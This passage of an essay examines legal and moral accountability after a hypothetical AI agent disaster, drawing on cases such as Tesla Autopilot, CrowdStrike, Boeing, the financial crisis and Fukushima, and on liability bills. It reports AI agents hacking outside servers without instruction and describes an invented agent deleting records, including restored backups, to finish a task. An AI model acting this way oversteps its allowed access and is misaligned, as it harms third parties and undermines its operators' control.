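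Deepwater Horizon shows how a rich company can pay far more than its share of the fault, but it is weaker evidence that the developer of an AI system would be that company. BP had not built the rig. It was more like a deployer that hires specialists and decides how to use their equipment. Cameron, which made the safety device that failed to seal the well, paid BP $250 million in a settlement, and Barbier assigned Cameron no share of the fault. If a giant bank had deployed the agent in the invented incident, it might have been in BP's position.

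### Benavides v. Tesla

A recent Florida case is closer to AI, and there the company that built the system did pay more than the person using it. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend.

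In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The law firm WSHB, which represents defendants, called this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot.

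McGee had been careless, as Rafaela Vasquez had been in the Uber case. But this time a jury heard evidence about the company's conduct, including how it had advertised Autopilot. The plaintiffs also obtained crash data that Tesla had told them did not exist, after an independent researcher recovered it. The judge penalised Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

Tesla may not have to pay all of it. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, where the case was still pending that summer. In July, Florida, Georgia and Alabama asked the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $130 million. With that limit, Tesla would still owe about $170 million in total, four times its share of the victims' losses. The states argued that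 excessive awards discourage useful innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected that the verdict would require carmakers to add features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation contends in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

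A software company can also limit what it owes through its contracts. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the company's contract with Delta capped its liability at less than $10 million. They also asked why Delta had taken so much longer than other airlines to recover.

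Delta sued in Georgia that October. Georgia courts generally refuse to enforce such caps for gross negligence, the failure to take even slight care. Delta therefore alleged gross negligence, claiming that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had first tried the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a judge allowed that claim and one for computer trespass to proceed, without deciding whether either was true. If Delta proved gross negligence, it could recover at least fifty times as much as the cap allows.

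AI labs' commercial terms usually contain similar caps. In the invented incident, the payments company might be able to recover only what it had paid for the agent over the past year. The cap would not bind the shops and workers, who never signed that contract, but they would still need a valid claim of their own. Passengers who sued CrowdStrike over cancelled flights had no contract with it either, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 because federal airline law overrode their claims.

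A contract can also protect a lab by making the customer promise to cover any claims that outsiders bring against the lab. BP was rich enough to keep its promise to Transocean, but the payments company could not cover a $10 billion loss, so its promise would give the lab little protection.

### Proposals to exempt labs

All of this assumes that legislators don't change the law. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) describes his testimony as one of several warnings from current and former officials against letting AI companies decide how the government regulates them.

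Bessent was blunter in a television interview the following week. He claimed that the labs had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world and then asked the government for "a liability shield", which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The claim that labs had asked for an exemption is Bessent's own. In the public appeals that Pringle describes, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for slower development and government safety rules. A lab might still hope that complying with such rules would protect it in court, and Bessent may have had that in mind.

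Members of Congress have proposed both limiting and expanding AI developers' liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish certain information about how the models work. The AI LEAD Act, introduced later that year, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Florida's legislature considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems, but Electrek reports that the bill died in committee in March 2026.

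In 2025, a bill in Congress included a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier supported the ban, partly because he thought it was too early to rely on tort law while people were still working out norms for AI. Weil replied in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that the ban could remove developing forms of accountability without replacing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

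Nuclear liability law offers a possible compromise. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the amount of insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues observe that this should get money to victims quickly, but that the cap doesn't limit the harm itself. If an accident cost more than the cap, the victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. A similar law for AI would make labs more certain to pay something after a disaster, though less likely to cover the full cost.

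### Who would pay the $10 billion

Suppose a jury in the invented incident finds the payments company 50% at fault, the contractor 25%, the lab 20% and the operator 5%. The payments company has $2 billion, the contractor has $50 million and the operator has nothing. The lab can pay whatever the court orders. The victims' losses total $10 billion, and nobody owes punitive damages.

| Party | Share of the fault | Share of the loss | Pays if each owes only its share | Pays under joint and several liability |
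|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 20% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $7.95 billion |
| Payments company | 50% | $5 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Contractor | 25% | $2.5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| Operator | 5% | $500 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | 100% | $10 billion | $4.05 billion | $10 billion |

If each party owes only its own share, the victims receive $4.05 billion and never recover the other $5.95 billion. Under joint and several liability, they can collect that amount from the lab, which then pays $7.95 billion, almost four times its share. The lab would have a legal right to reclaim the excess from the others, but they would have no money left. Even if the jury had found the lab only 1% at fault and the payments company 69%, the lab would pay $7.95 billion.

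The result also depends on where the victims sue. California applies joint and several liability to financial losses, so the lab could owe the full $7.95 billion there. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, which is why Tesla owed $43 million of the $129 million in compensation. Texas usually makes a defendant responsible for the whole award only if it is more than 50% at fault. In Florida or Texas, the lab would owe $2 billion.

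The lab might also owe nothing. If the court decided that the lab had no duty to protect strangers from purely financial losses, the victims could collect at most $2.05 billion from the payments company and the contractor, and they might raise the same defence. Because the law is so uncertain, both sides would have good reason to settle. A lab that faced joint and several liability and thought it had an even chance of losing might pay about $4 billion, twice its share of the fault, to avoid a trial. The victims would still be billions of dollars short.

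## The view that named leaders are punished

If a lab pays $4 billion after a disaster, the money comes from its shareholders and insurers. Many people would also want the person who approved the release to be punished, because they expect more of senior people. Some politicians already promise such punishment. In the headline of his October 2026 announcement of an AI bill, carried by Targeted News Service, Senator Chris Murphy told developers to put safety first "or Face Prison Time".

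Leaders can lose their jobs, be sued or be convicted, and the historical record differs greatly among the three. A board can dismiss a chief executive quickly. In a civil case, the plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and the company or its insurer often pays. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually including proof of what the defendant knew or intended.

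### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing's board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. He left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a claim by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. He did not admit wrongdoing, and prosecutors never charged him.

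Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, who had dealt with regulators over pilot training. They accused him of hiding a change that let the software act at lower speeds. In a 2016 message to a colleague, Forkner had written that he had lied to the regulators "unknowingly". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours.

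Boeing itself agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, and prosecutors suspended a charge of conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the Justice Department made a new $1.1 billion deal with Boeing that avoided a trial. In November the judge criticised the deal but dismissed the charge, and families of the victims appealed.

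Boeing's chief executive lost his job and paid a modest sum, the company paid billions, and nobody went to prison. The official cases were all about what Boeing and its staff had told regulators or investors, and prosecutors did not charge anyone with designing an unsafe aircraft.

### The savings and loan crisis

The best precedent for punishing leaders is the American savings and loan crisis. Savings and loans were small banks that mostly lent money for houses. More than 1,000 of them failed between 1986 and 1995, which cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

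Writers quote different numbers of convictions. By 1992 the Justice Department had counted 839 in savings and loan cases it classed as major, from about 1,100 people charged. The figure of more than 1,000, which the former regulator William Black often uses, includes later years. Both totals include dishonest borrowers and property developers as well as bank executives, because the department called a case major if it involved at least $100,000 or an owner, director or officer of the institution.

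Some of those convicted were top executives. Charles Keating controlled Lincoln Savings in California, whose branches sold his parent company's risky bonds to thousands of customers, many of them elderly. State and federal juries convicted him of fraud. He had served about four and a half years by the time courts overturned both convictions in 1996 because of errors at the trials. He pleaded guilty to four lesser fraud counts in 1999 and did not return to prison.

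Many of the crimes were simple. Owners lent depositors' money to themselves or their friends, or sold the same land back and forth at rising prices to create false profits. Prosecutors could trace the money to a person who had gained from it.

### The financial crisis of 2008

After 2008 hardly any senior American banker went to prison. The *Financial Times* counted 47 bankers worldwide sentenced to prison over the crisis by 2018. Iceland had jailed 25 of them and the United States one, Kareem Serageldin, a senior trader at Credit Suisse. He received two and a half years for overstating the value of mortgage bonds to hide losses. The American count leaves out dozens of executives at smaller banks and mortgage companies who were convicted after federal investigations, mostly of fraud.

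The heads of the largest firms fared much better. Angelo Mozilo ran Countrywide, one of the biggest lenders to Americans with poor credit. In 2010 he agreed to a $67.5 million settlement with the SEC, which had accused him of misleading investors about the quality of Countrywide's loans. His former company covered $20 million of the settlement. Prosecutors dropped their criminal inquiry the following year.

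One explanation is that regulators sent far fewer cases to prosecutors. Prosecutors depend on bank examiners to find suspicious loans, because examiners know where to look in a bank's records. Syracuse University researchers who collect federal records found that bank regulators referred 1,837 cases to the Justice Department in 1995, but an average of 72 a year between 2007 and 2010. Prosecutors probably missed many cases as a result. The drop in referrals cannot explain all of the difference, because the official inquiry into the crisis did refer several senior people to the department, which charged none of them.

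Prosecutors had also become used to settling with companies. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice. The firm collapsed, and about 28,000 American employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. After the Andersen case, prosecutors were reluctant to risk destroying a large employer, and in 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. JPMorgan settled claims over its mortgage bonds for $13 billion that year, and Bank of America settled similar claims for $16.65 billion in 2014. A settlement gives prosecutors a large success without a trial. They can still charge the company's executives, but the law professor Brandon Garrett found that they charged individuals in only about a third of such cases.

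Intent is also hard to prove. In 2009 prosecutors tried Ralph Cioffi and Matthew Tannin, who had managed two failed hedge funds at the investment bank Bear Stearns. Tannin had worried in an email that the market for risky mortgages might be "toast", and days later he told investors he was comfortable with the funds' position. Prosecutors called this fraud. The defence answered that the emails showed two men arguing over an uncertain market, and the jury acquitted both. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, argued in a 2014 essay that prosecutors overstated the difficulty of proving intent, because American courts allow juries to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But prosecutors would still need evidence that an executive suspected the truth and avoided learning it, so one who honestly believed that house prices would keep rising would have a defence.

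### Iceland

Iceland's three largest banks collapsed within days of one another in October 2008. The government appointed Ólafur Hauksson, a small-town police chief, as special prosecutor, and his office eventually grew to around 100 people.

The best-known case concerned Kaupthing, Iceland's largest bank. Weeks before it failed, it announced that a member of Qatar's ruling family had bought about 5% of its shares, which made the bank look healthy. Kaupthing had secretly lent the money for the purchase. In 2015 Iceland's Supreme Court upheld prison sentences for four men, including five and a half years for the former chief executive, Hreiðar Már Sigurðsson, and four years for the former chairman. Several of the men left prison after about a year, when a change in the law let them serve more of their time at home.

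Iceland's prosecutions support the first two explanations for the American record. Hauksson had investigators who worked on little else, and the banks had already failed, so he did not have to worry about destroying them or settle for a fine. The cases also suggest that intent is easier to prove when a bank has faked something, because documents showed that bankers had arranged hidden loans and misled the market. Prosecutors also charged executives with breach of trust, a crime that covers knowingly exceeding their authority and putting the bank's money at risk. But nobody went to prison merely for letting the banks grow to about ten times the size of the national economy. A special court tried Geir Haarde, the prime minister during the collapse, for neglecting the danger. It convicted him only of failing to hold cabinet meetings about it, and gave him no punishment.

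### The Fukushima executives

The case against three executives of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was a direct attempt to punish leaders for running a risk. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the company's nuclear plant at Fukushima, and three reactors melted down. Three years earlier, a calculation made for TEPCO had shown that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant, which stood about 10 metres above the sea. The company asked outside engineers to study the matter further instead of building defences.

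Japanese prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, but a panel of citizens overruled them. In 2016, court-appointed lawyers charged the former chairman and two former vice-presidents with negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mostly hospital patients who died after a chaotic evacuation. A Tokyo court acquitted all three in 2019. It found that the forecast behind the calculation was not reliable enough to require the company to shut the plant down, which the court considered the only sure way to have prevented the accident. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two surviving defendants in March 2025.

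Shareholders initially did better in the civil courts. In 2022 a judge ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen, then worth around $95 billion, but a higher court reversed the order in June 2025.

An AI executive would recognise this defence. TEPCO had a warning from a serious source, but experts disagreed about it and acting on it would have been very expensive. A lab chief who releases a model after a worrying test result can usually find someone competent who thought the result was unimportant.

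### Two security chiefs

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in November 2016, when hackers told the company that they had stolen the personal data of about 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to it ten days before. He did not tell the agency or the public about the new theft. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and the hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

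A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the agency's investigation and of concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Prosecutors did not charge him with failing to protect the data. They also did not charge Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, although the trial included evidence that he knew about the payment.

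Tim Brown was the head of security at SolarWinds, a software company. Russian spies hid malicious code in a SolarWinds update that about 18,000 customers downloaded, and used the code to enter the networks of several federal agencies. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown for fraud, claiming that they had praised the company's security in public while staff privately described serious weaknesses. The case was civil, so Brown did not face prison. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of it, including the claim that weak security was itself a failure of the company's internal controls, but let a claim about a security statement on the company's website proceed. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, and Brown kept his job throughout.

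### Why concealment is easier to prosecute

In most of these cases, prosecutors and regulators did better when they could accuse somebody of hiding or faking something. To convict a person of a cover-up, they need to show that a statement was false and that the speaker knew it, and the evidence may be a single email. Convicting someone of running a risk is harder, because they usually have to show that the danger was clear at the time, that this particular person should have acted, and that acting would have prevented the harm. A big decision also involves many people, each of whom can say that somebody else approved it.

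Forkner's acquittal shows that even a charge of deception can fail when the defendant may not have known the truth. Prosecutors had more success against Don Blankenship, who was chief executive of Massey Energy when an explosion at one of its West Virginia coal mines killed 29 people in 2010. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules but acquitted him of lying to investors and regulators, and he served a year in prison. The rules on ventilation and coal dust were specific, inspectors had cited the mine hundreds of times, and Blankenship had received regular reports of the violations. American food and drug law goes further and can hold executives responsible for work they delegated. In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse even though he had delegated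 the cleaning to others.

Legislators can therefore make it a crime to run a risk, but only by writing a rule that an executive can break. The United States has few such rules for AI labs, so prosecutors have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

### Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The Florida Attorney General's Office called it the first such suit by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The complaint has ten counts, according to PPC Land (2026), including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability for a defective design, and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida is seeking damages, court orders to change how ChatGPT treats children, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

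Altman's position alone does not make him liable for what OpenAI did. American courts generally require evidence that an executive took part in the wrongdoing, or knew about it and could have stopped it. The complaint tries to meet this standard. It alleges that OpenAI overruled staff who wanted more time and cut months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model to about a week, so that it could release the model a day before a Google announcement. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who accused Altman in sworn testimony of "a consistent pattern of lying". No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The state accuses OpenAI and Altman of hiding risks as well as taking them, so much of the case is about deception, which fits the earlier record.

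Florida also has a criminal investigation open. State prosecutors began it in spring 2026 after reading ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, who shot two people dead at Florida State University in April 2025. The investigation concerns a chatbot's answers to a killer, so even a successful prosecution might be of little help in predicting what would happen in a case where an agent acted without anybody asking it to.

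The civil suit now bears more directly on that problem. In September Florida asked the court for an emergency order restricting ChatGPT, citing incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked into outside servers and government websites (Sutton, 2026). The request was part of the June lawsuit and did not add a criminal charge (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

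### Criminal intent under hacking law

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Broadly, it makes it a crime to enter a computer knowingly or intentionally without permission. Congress wrote it for human intruders, a point Sokhansanj (2026) makes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*

Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). This requirement is a problem when nobody told an agent to break in, as was the case when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The law covers recklessness only for damage that follows an intentional break-in, so it does not cover carelessness about whether an agent will break in.

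Former officials disagree about what prosecutors could do. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the hacking law as it stands. Kiran Raj, another former senior official there, said it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that any of the companies had intended the break-ins. But Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, believes the department has laws it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent escaped and did serious damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of its maker. Raj and Zweiback both spoke to the Associated Press (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

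Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that if the reports on OpenAI's incidents said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it leaves out a legal difference between employees and AI agents. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job, because the employee is a person with intentions of their own. American courts have no settled way to treat a machine's apparent intentions like that. Ohm acknowledged that having to prove intent could limit a prosecution, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

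Ignorance may become a weaker defence for companies with each incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and cybersecurity, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim it did not know what its agent might do. That argument is strong for negligence or recklessness but weaker under the present hacking law, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that a particular agent is breaking into a particular computer. An executive who learned of an attack in progress and let it continue would be at much greater legal risk.

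Federal investigators seem unlikely to test the law's limits for now. FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that the bureau should pursue people who built rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard would exclude every known incident at the major labs. Attorney General Todd Blanche described a broader scope, saying that the Justice Department would investigate anyone connected with AI who broke criminal law. Patel attributed his limit partly to resources, and a disaster with thousands of victims could quickly change the bureau's priorities.

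### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to lower the standard of proof. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking law. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, gives its main terms:

- An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowing that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
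- A developer would face both if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences.

The rule for developers is more radical. Two days before the bill's release, Hawley described it as covering "reckless design", but "should have known" is normally a negligence standard. The large labs test their models for hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. A trial would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, much as a negligence case does, but the defendant could face a criminal penalty. State prosecutors would also gain the power to prosecute a federal crime, which is usually left to federal prosecutors.

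It is less clear who would go to prison. Murphy has said that executives could be jailed if their products cause harm. But the "developer" is usually a company, which can be fined but not jailed. Prosecutors would need to link a particular executive to the missing safeguards, unless courts applied something like the supermarket rule from *Park*.

The bill was at a very early stage in October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it, but in their press releases the senators said only that they had "announced" it. At a hearing on 30 September, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans put more weight on staying ahead of China. Hawley's narrower bill, the GUARD Act, has gone further. According to his office, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved it in April, and it would impose criminal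 penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others. Senators evidently find it easier to agree on a specific harm to children than on a general duty to control agents.

Hawley's investigation may be a more immediate danger to executives than his bill. In September he sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Knowingly giving a false answer to a congressional investigation can be a crime, even if the conduct under investigation was legal.

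### The prediction for the invented incident

The public would probably find it hard to forgive the lab's chief executive for approving the release after seeing the test results. Reporters would name the chief executive in headlines as soon as those results came out, and congressional committees would demand testimony.

The first leader to lose a job would probably be the head of the payments company, who had cut the night shift and whose customers went unpaid. The lab's chief executive might be harder to remove. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being candid with it, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A founder with loyal employees and investors could survive a scandal that would end an ordinary executive's career.

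State attorneys general and shareholders are also likely to sue the chief executive personally. These lawsuits would probably end in settlements, with the lab or its insurers paying most of the money.

Prison is unlikely on the facts so far. The hacking law and the Hawley–Murphy bill, which also deals with hacking, fit the case badly because the agent used permissions the contractor had given it rather than breaking in. If prosecutors brought a charge over the decision to release the agent, they would face the defence that worked for the Fukushima executives, that the warning was real but uncertain. The paragraph in the customer documentation was easy to miss, but it would also help the defence by making it harder to argue that the lab hid the fault.

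The chief executive's conduct after the loss could change this. If the lab falsely told investigators that its tests had never found such a fault, or if somebody deleted the results, prosecutors could present that to a jury. The most likely defendant would then be whoever signed the statement or ordered the deletion, who might be the head of safety or a lawyer instead of the chief executive.

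## The view that blame spreads until nobody is held responsible

Some people expect that nobody in particular would take the blame after a large AI failure, because several companies, hundreds of employees and a government that allowed the release would all have contributed to it and could each point to someone else. If an AI agent caused the failure, the chief executive who approved its release could say that nobody on the safety team had objected. The safety team could say that it had reported the test results and that the decision belonged to the chief executive. Both statements might be true. Scholars made this argument about governments and power stations long before anyone applied it to AI.

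### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. The problem is that so many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, starts from the usual conditions for holding a person responsible, which are that something the person did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, and that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The argument's next premise is that few people in a large organisation meet these conditions, since the people who knew about a flaw may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. Thompson thinks that even if an inquiry found everyone who made a mistake and blamed each of them fairly, the harm would still be greater than all the shares of blame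 combined. In the invented incident, the contractor's time-saving shortcut seems a small fault beside a loss of $10 billion.

A lab could exploit the conditions about cause, ignorance and compulsion as excuses, but Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, answers each one. For example, a lab might argue that a rival would have released a similar agent anyway. Thompson replies that this excuses one party only by supposing that somebody else would have been responsible instead. The rival could make the same argument, and then nobody would be responsible for anything both companies were willing to do.

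Ignorance is no excuse if a competent executive should have expected the general kind of mistake that occurred. The head of an oil company should foresee that a drilling crew under pressure to finish quickly is likely to skip some procedure, even without knowing which one. As for compulsion, officials who claim they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. A lab under commercial pressure to release a model can still decide how much to spend on safeguards.

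Thompson also advises investigators to describe the outcome narrowly. Nobody at BP personally polluted the Gulf of Mexico, but particular supervisors ignored warnings that equipment might fail. Similarly, somebody at the lab decided that one paragraph in the customer documentation was enough warning.

Thompson accepts that these answers reduce the problem without removing it. The proposed remedy is to put named people in charge of monitoring how an organisation divides its duties and correcting the flaws, so that it is clear whom to blame if they neglect the job. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best usually have friends or former colleagues in it.

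### Normal accidents

After studying Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow made a different argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that small faults will sooner or later combine into a disaster in any system with two features. Its parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see, and it is "tightly coupled", meaning that one step follows another so quickly that a failure spreads before anybody can stop it. Perrow called such accidents normal because they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not prevent them, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In the invented incident, for example, the backups restored the deleted records, and the agent treated the restored copies as more duplicates to remove.

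A lab could accept both premises and call the loss an unlucky combination of small faults. It could also dispute the second premise. An agent that must wait for approval before deleting anything is not tightly coupled to the records, so the lab could say the payments company and its contractor created the danger by letting the agent run unsupervised.

The first defence would misuse Perrow's work. He blamed the people who choose to run systems that are bound to fail, and wanted to abandon nuclear power for that reason. A lab that called accidents inevitable would be giving a reason not to have released the agent. Perrow also refused to excuse bankers in this way, arguing in *The Meltdown Was Not an Accident* (2010) that many financial leaders had known they were taking dangerous risks and that the system's complexity had mostly helped them hide it.

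Other researchers doubt that such accidents are inevitable. A group at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have both of the features Perrow described, and found that constant training and checking kept serious accidents very rare. If they are right, a company that has a "normal accident" may have taken less care than it could have.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias applied the argument to learning machines in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He assumed that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its user can fully do either. Matthias concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of the harm such machines do. Society would have to either give up the machines,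 which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

A lab would most want to claim that nobody can predict what the machine will do. Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'* sets out the legal version of this claim. A developer could argue that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable, or that the AI's unexpected action broke the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the victim's loss. In a criminal case, it could add that a human had the guilty state of mind but a machine committed the act, so no single defendant met both requirements for guilt.

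Matthias's premise fits today's models imperfectly. A lab usually does most of a model's training before it sells access, so it can test much the same model that its customers will use. Testing cannot reveal everything the model might do, but it can reveal kinds of behaviour, which is all that Thompson's standard for executives requires. In the invented incident, the lab had seen its agent delete data to finish a task, so it could hardly call the loss unforeseeable, even though it did not know which records the agent would delete or when. A responsibility gap would be more plausible if a carefully tested model did something that testing had given no sign of.

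### What aviation and medicine show about opacity

Aviation supports Killoran and Park's point that responsibility does not depend on full traceability. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, killing 230 people, American investigators concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded but never established for certain what ignited it. They still listed two design decisions as contributing factors: Boeing had put heat-producing equipment under the tank, and both Boeing and its regulator had relied entirely on keeping sparks out, without making the vapour less flammable.

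Medicine has a closer parallel, because doctors often cannot tell whether a drug harmed a particular patient. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common, so few patients could prove that Vioxx had caused theirs. Their lawyers concentrated on what Merck had known. In a trial published in 2000, patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking an older drug, and Merck had suggested that this was because the older drug protected the heart. Merck won most of the cases that reached a jury, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the rest, without admitting fault.

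Makers of aircraft and drugs need official approval before they can sell a product, and the approval process leaves a detailed record of what they tested and found. American AI labs face fewer such requirements, so investigators might have to depend on whatever records a lab had chosen to keep after a disaster. The difficulty of explaining how a model works would be a weak excuse for the people who built it, but a lack of evidence about what they did could protect them from blame.

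### The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission

An inquiry can also fail to settle who was to blame even when it has plenty of evidence. Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to explain the previous year's crash. Democratic leaders appointed six of its ten members and Republican leaders the other four. When the commission published its conclusions in January 2011, the six Democrats supported them and the four Republicans dissented, Fox News reported.

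The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis had been avoidable and blamed almost everyone involved, including regulators, company boards, unprepared policy makers, and the households and Wall Street firms that had borrowed too much. It also called the three main credit rating agencies, which had given high ratings to risky mortgage investments, "key enablers" of the collapse.

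Three of the Republicans, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, complained that this was too broad. "Not everything that went wrong during the financial crisis caused the crisis," they wrote, according to Courthouse News. Their statement, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, listed ten essential causes, including a worldwide credit bubble, a housing bubble and banks' large bets on mortgages. Thompson points out that this list focused more on impersonal forces than on the people who made the decisions.

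The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, wrote a separate 108-page dissent. He mainly blamed the government for pushing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed mortgage companies, to support risky lending. The other three dissenters rejected this as too simple, so party membership predicted who would sign the report better than it predicted what each member believed. Still, the disagreement was politically useful, because blaming reckless banks and weak regulators supported stricter rules, while blaming housing policy supported less government interference.

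The commission on the 11 September 2001 terrorist attacks avoided such a split by declining to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Its members agreed on a report that blamed, among other things, a "failure of imagination". Thompson considers that phrase too vague for anybody to know which jobs to change. He prefers commissions of experts and citizens with weaker ties to the political parties. The Deepwater Horizon commission was closer to that model, and it identified specific mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. If Congress let party leaders choose the members of an inquiry into an AI disaster, the members might have to choose between naming culprits and agreeing with one another.

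### Grenfell Tower

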